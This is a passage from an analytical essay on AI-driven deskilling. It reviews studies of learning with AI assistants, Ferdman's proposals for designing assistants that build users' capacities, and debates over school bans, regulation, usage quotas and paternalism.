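Students have a better reason to resist using AI, but many still use it. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam that supposedly banned AI. After the professor announced a supervised final exam, many students dropped the course, and the average on the final was 49%. Deming, an economist at Harvard, concludes that some students have the self-control to work out good uses of AI on their own, but many more do not. He also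 thinks an unenforceable ban is unfair to honest students, who fear falling behind classmates who ignore it. That fear comes from the situation, so more self-control would not remove it.

We cannot tell from the two Brown scores how much anyone's ability declined. A pilot described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) produced a similar gap between assignments with AI available and supervised exams without it. The paper does not attribute the gap to AI, because assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

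How people use AI makes a large difference. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. The hint users did about as well as the control group, so the assistant neither harmed them nor taught them much.

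Shen and Tamkin found a similar split when they watched recordings of their programmers. Four people who delegated all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code had the highest average, 86%. Two people are too few to prove much, but their result fits the view that what matters is how much thinking the user does, even if the AI writes the first draft.

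These differences do not prove that good habits are enough, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who chose well may have been different from the start. In Liu and colleagues' data, the 12% who reported not using the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, although both groups worked under nearly the same conditions. Leaving a sidebar closed cannot plausibly have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more diligent or more interested in ways that the short test at the beginning did not detect.

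Even if the manner of use causes the difference, the finding fits both sides of the dispute, and both could be right. A defender of individual responsibility can advise people to ask for hints and insist on understanding the answer. Ferdman can reply that most people in the experiment asked for answers because the tool made that easiest, and that the same people would have behaved differently with a tool that offered hints first.

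Reviews of AI in education leave the same ambiguity. In November, Stanford's AI Hub for Education published *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of research on schools. It covers 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reported for Education Week that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, wrote that AI was most useful when it helped students to understand and practise concepts. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who wrote the review, warn against generalising broadly to American schools.

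Deming, who had begun the year as a sceptic, reached a more positive conclusion from a different set of more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. He counted 49 with broadly positive effects on learning, 16 with mixed or null results and 10 with negative ones. His count treats small and large effects alike. It also includes studies of tools that researchers or companies built for teaching, and using these may have little in common with using a chatbot at home. Summaries in this field also need to be read with care. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reported on an audit that found serious flaws in such syntheses, all of which had favoured AI.

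Still, positive results on this scale are hard to reconcile with a simple view that AI makes people less able. They are compatible with Ferdman's position, since she holds that AI can contribute to both good and bad environments.

Experiments in which researchers, rather than users, decide how the tool behaves provide better evidence about the environment. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to guide them partly prevented this harm. The students did not have to choose the better way of working themselves, because much of that choice was built into the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly presents evidence that metacognitive feedback, which prompts users to reflect on their own thinking, reduces how much they offload to an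 assistant.

Meltzer also reported from the Stanford review that educational AI tools are not necessarily better than general chatbots. The environment can change the outcome, but labeling a tool a "tutor" does not guarantee that it will. A successful design also does not prove that willpower would have failed, because these comparisons did not include a group that received the ordinary tool with good advice on using it.

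### An experiment that could decide between them

To find out whether advice is enough, researchers would have to compare it directly with a change to the tool. They could randomly assign people to four groups. The first would receive an ordinary assistant, and the second would receive the same assistant with training in how to use it without becoming dependent. The third would receive an assistant that asks for the user's own attempt or offers hints before answering, and the fourth would receive both the training and the altered assistant. Everyone should be free to override the settings, because the question is what people do when the easy option is still available. A fifth group without AI would show whether any of the other four had declined or only improved more slowly.

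The experiment should last at least a year, with tests of unaided performance at the start, at intervals, and again some weeks after people stop using the assistant. The tests should cover several activities, such as writing an argument, planning a complicated project and settling a disagreement with another person, and at least one for which participants had not used AI. If people got worse only at the activities they had delegated, that would indicate a loss of skills. If they also reasoned less well or gave up sooner in other activities, that would support Ferdman's claim about capacities.

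Ferdman's case for structural change would be strongest if the altered assistant protected people from deskilling and training alone did not. If training worked equally well and people kept up the habits it taught, willpower would seem a much better defence than she allows. The researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who ignored the advice or switched the hints off, because otherwise the most diligent people would again make their method look more effective than it is.

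*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that researchers already have the tools to close the gap in the evidence. But assigning unusual AI assistants to individuals would miss part of what Ferdman describes, because their colleagues and friends would still have ordinary ones. To test whether a whole community stops valuing a capacity, researchers would need to assign assistants to entire schools or workplaces and follow the newcomers who learn from the people already there.

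## Changing products, schools and institutions

Ferdman proposes remedies without waiting for experiments of that kind. Most of her advice is for designers of AI assistants. She addresses public institutions and governments in a few sentences and offers nothing specific for schools.

### What designers could change

Ferdman starts with recommender systems, the software that picks films, songs or posts for a user, because an assistant that suggests plans works in a similar way. She compares existing recommenders to vending machines because they quickly deliver something predictable and keep offering people what they already know. She would prefer recommenders that work like a tool box, deliberately including surprises and challenges so that people explore. She calls the extra effort "productive friction".

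Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to fill a free Saturday. An assistant that works like a vending machine would suggest the café and the walk that the user chose last month. One that works like a tool box might mention a local choir that is short of tenors, or ask what the user has been meaning to try.

Ferdman thinks surprise helps because people can use an unexpected suggestion only if they notice that they don't know something and look into it. That takes initiative and cognitive patience, the willingness to stay with something difficult. She thinks people risk losing this patience when they skim on screens instead of reading deeply. Small surprises also give people practice for life-changing decisions.

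But people can accept a surprising suggestion as passively as a familiar one. Social media feeds often surprise their users without making them investigate anything. In the Saturday example, the question probably helps the user more than the choir does, because the user has to come up with the answer.

Her other design proposal is more convincing. She wants the assistant to be an interim tool that helps people become independent planners. It would openly guide them to stop using it and spend time with other people, rather than being always available. She suggests time limits, feedback and practical tips that people can use away from the screen. Companies would tell users at the outset that the product is meant to develop users' own capacities. They would also market it as a set of planning exercises, from errands to life goals, rather than as an all-purpose assistant.

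Ferdman doesn't specify how long the limits should last or how an assistant would detect that its user had learned to plan. A human mentor can often tell, but a designer would need a way to measure it.

Users can already ask a chatbot to surprise them or to make them less dependent on it, but Ferdman thinks this is not enough. She argues that only her "virtuous superheroes" are likely to ask, while people who have grown up with language models and have little experience of planning may come to rely on them. She adds that the request may not work, because developers train models to satisfy users, so over repeated use a model may drift back to popular suggestions. She therefore wants developers to train for surprise directly.

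The second reason is a conjecture about how models behave, and she reports no test of it. The first is easier to illustrate. *Designing Against Deskilling* notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer learning modes that emphasise guiding questions. But students have to choose these modes, and a student with an essay due in the morning has little reason to.

### A trial of two design changes

*Designing Against Deskilling* also reports a randomised trial of two ways to discourage people from asking an AI assistant for answers. In August 2026, the researchers had 704 adults in the UK practise fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. One group practised without an assistant. The other four groups practised with an assistant that gave only guidance unless a participant explicitly asked for the answer.

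Two of those four groups received metacognitive feedback, a short message after each problem about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, earned points according to how much of the work they did themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

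| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the whole answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a whole answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both effects passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided tests but would narrowly miss significance in the stricter two-sided tests. There was also little harm to prevent, since the group with only the assistant did not do significantly worse than the group without AI.

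The points did not improve test scores, although people who earned them used the assistant less overall and reported more mental effort than those who received feedback. Penalising AI use therefore seems a poor substitute for helping people notice when relying on it deprives them of practice they need.

The assistant's default behaviour may have mattered as much as the feedback. Fewer than 40% of the people with only the assistant ever asked it for a whole answer, whereas most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly wanted answers. The researchers suggest that the extra effort of asking explicitly was enough to discourage people. This supports Ferdman's view that a small change in the environment can partly replace willpower. The feedback left every decision to the user, so it supported self-control rather than replacing it, and a designer could combine the two approaches.

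The trial took one session and tested a skill, not a capacity. Participants were also paid to finish it, whereas ordinary users can leave. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, describe two less encouraging results. In a two-year trial in schools, Khanmigo, an AI tutor designed to coach students without giving answers, produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. In a small study, people learned less from a chatbot that asked them questions than from one that gave them answers, because most of those questioned disengaged.

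Richardson and colleagues conclude that designers should consider which parts of an activity to leave to the person, rather than how much friction to add. This seems a better guide than Ferdman's productive friction. For example, making an assistant slower to book a train ticket would annoy the user without exercising any ability worth keeping.

### Why companies might refuse

Ferdman asks designers to work against over-reliance but does not explain why their employers would let them. An assistant that met her goal would teach its users to manage without it, and some of them would cancel their subscriptions.

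Chalkidis and Søgaard, two researchers at the University of Copenhagen, deal with this problem directly. They draw on Ferdman's article to explain what deskilling is and why it matters, including how people lose control over a skill and the sense that mastering it is worthwhile. But they define deskilling as the loss of skills, such as writing, coding and wood carving, and so largely drop her distinction between skills and capacities. Their definition makes deskilling easier to measure, but it includes losses that she would consider harmless.

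They also looked for evidence that the field was neglecting the problem by searching the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, they found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, and none from any year on deskilling. Technical documents for seven companies' models also contained little about these threats. A keyword search can miss papers that describe the same problem in other words, but that would not easily explain such a large imbalance. The search period also excludes newer studies, such as Liu and colleagues' experiments.

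Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, though they acknowledge that these rest heavily on their own perception. Companies focus first on what the law requires and what makes customers trust a product. Harm to someone's thinking is also harder to detect than a violent image, because it may appear only over many conversations.

Their first remedy, critical AI feedback, resembles Ferdman's tool box. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 for a recipe, and it gave a long answer at once. After they added an instruction to protect the user's thinking, it asked questions that might prompt the user to check the fridge. They gave three examples of this kind but did not test the idea on users. They also propose technical methods that Ferdman leaves out, suggesting that developers put this behaviour into a model's standing instructions or reward it during training.

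They also share her interest in disengagement but want stricter measures. They expect dependent users to ignore an assistant's suggestion to take a break, as smokers ignore warnings on cigarette packets, so they favour enforced quotas, especially for vulnerable users such as teenagers who use AI heavily. The obstacle is commercial rather than technical, since companies already cut off people on free plans who reach a limit.

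A company that introduced such a quota alone would risk losing customers to rivals without one. Students can likewise switch from a tutor that withholds answers to a chatbot that gives them. A rule covering every large provider would reduce this disadvantage, though people could still download free models and run them themselves. Chalkidis and Søgaard therefore call for regulation, as well as information campaigns to counter the industry's publicity. Campaigns alone would do little about the problem Ferdman describes, because individuals would still have to resist products that are as tempting as before.

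Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that existing law largely misses the problem. The European Union's AI Act bans certain intentional subliminal techniques, but in their view it would not cover unintended dependence, which is the kind of harm Ferdman's argument concerns. They regard China as the exception. In 2026, its internet regulator announced interim measures for human-like AI services, including risk assessments, limits on usage time and reminders to users. These measures aim to protect mental health, so they would address deskilling only indirectly.

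### Libraries, public spaces and government

Some of Ferdman's remedies do not require AI companies to cooperate. She argues that a good environment must include public libraries, community centres and high-quality public spaces, where people meet by arrangement and by chance. Shared experiences in such places help people learn to value their social capacities together. Here too, she thinks permitting contact is not enough.

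These places would make up for what people lose elsewhere, whatever happens to the assistants. But Ferdman does not discuss who would pay for them or how they would attract people who have stopped going out, and a library cannot bring people into contact unless they visit it.

Ferdman's appeal to government is even more general. She writes that the duty to maintain good environments requires attention to institutions, culture and governance as well as design, but she names no law or regulator. In the abstract of a talk on the same argument, she refers more directly to "a political morality that regulates against 'capacity-hostile' AI environments". She sets no threshold for hostility, however, so a regulator could not apply this principle as it stands.

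Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, offers a procedure that could fill part of this gap, though without citing Ferdman. Before an institution adopts an AI system, it would write a short capacity impact statement covering these points:

- which practice will change, and who is responsible for it;
- which capacity the old practice developed or demonstrated;
- who needs that capacity or relies on others having it;
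- how people will still get to exercise it, and what evidence will show this;
- what observable sign will trigger a review.

In Yao's example, a university has to change a research essay assignment if the essays improve but students repeatedly cannot defend their choice of sources. Each institution sets its own threshold in advance, which is more practical than waiting for a general definition of hostility. But Yao's main concern is whether people can still question and answer for work they delegate to AI, so a review of this kind might miss a decline in friendship even if it detected a decline in judgement.

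### Schools

Ferdman proposes no programme for schools in her article. She cites a newspaper report about students in Manchester who were to learn empathy and time management, but only as tentative evidence that young people struggle with such skills. However, a school that accepted her account of habituation and mentors would protect the hours that teachers and pupils spend working through problems together, and would judge software by its effect on those hours.

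In September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that the two largest school districts in the United States had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The bans are a useful test case for Ferdman's argument, but her article appeared ten months earlier, so what follows applies her ideas and is not her own assessment.

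A ban changes the environment for everybody at once. Pupils who write their own essays have less reason to fear falling behind classmates who use AI. They also practise alongside others, which matters if people learn from one another to value a capacity. These advantages are weaker for work done at home, such as the take-home exam at Brown that had supposedly banned AI, because a school cannot easily see what happens there.

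Whether a ban encourages anything depends on what pupils do in class. If they draft an argument, read it to one another, answer the teacher's objections and rewrite it, the ban protects that work from a tempting shortcut. But if they fill in worksheets that the teacher checks only for completion, the ban removes a tool and leaves an environment that was already poor.

Yao argues that an institution has to decide what an assignment should show about a student, and that banning AI does not settle this. Some exercises should exclude AI because their purpose is fluency or memory. That reasoning fits New York's policy fairly well, since younger pupils are still learning to read, write and calculate. It fits the Los Angeles policy less well, because the moratorium also covers students who will soon have AI at university or work and could benefit from learning to use it with a teacher present. The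 moratorium also excludes the uses that looked most promising in the Stanford review, such as explanation and practice. But it is temporary, and the district could use the time to redesign its assignments.

### Disabled users and paternalism

Time limits and added effort could harm people who depend on an assistant. Someone with a memory impairment might use one to keep appointments, manage medication and live alone. A daily quota would cut that person off from activities that exercise many other capacities. Ferdman does not discuss this case, although she takes the idea of affordance shrinkage partly from a book about how disabled people improvise more habitable worlds. By her own test, the quota would narrow the field of affordances that the assistant widens for this person.

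Yao distinguishes formative friction, which gives people a real chance to exercise judgement, from exclusionary friction, such as needless paperwork and inaccessible interfaces. Formative friction must be proportionate, and users must be able to challenge or adapt it. The simplest way to meet this standard is to make hints and time limits the default and let anyone change them without proving a disability. Some people would switch them off for convenience. But if Ferdman is right that people tend to do what their environment encourages, many would keep the defaults.

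The objection from paternalism is harder to answer. Some adults would rather let software plan their week, and they may understand and accept the loss of skill. Ferdman does not discuss in the article what a government may do about them.

Ferdman could reply that no assistant is neutral, because companies already choose defaults that steer people, often towards more use. A public rule would then replace one influence with another. This is a reason to scrutinise the companies, but it does not show that governments should steer people towards perfectionist goals, especially since people can leave a company more easily than a state.

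The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. A public library does not force anyone to read, though taxpayers who reject Ferdman's ideal still help to pay for it. Honest marketing and adjustable defaults restrict adults very little. Schools already make many decisions for children, who have not yet developed the capacities they need to choose for themselves. An enforced quota for adults is much harder to defend.

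Chalkidis and Søgaard's concern with addiction offers a defence of quotas that does not depend on perfectionism. Under the definition they use, an addicted person repeatedly fails to control a behaviour despite serious harm. If people want to use an assistant less and cannot, a limit may help them do what they already want. That would justify quotas for some users, particularly if they chose the quota themselves and could not cancel it on impulse. But Ferdman's theory is most distinctively about contented users whose capacities are slowly weakening, and this argument would not justify imposing a quota on them.
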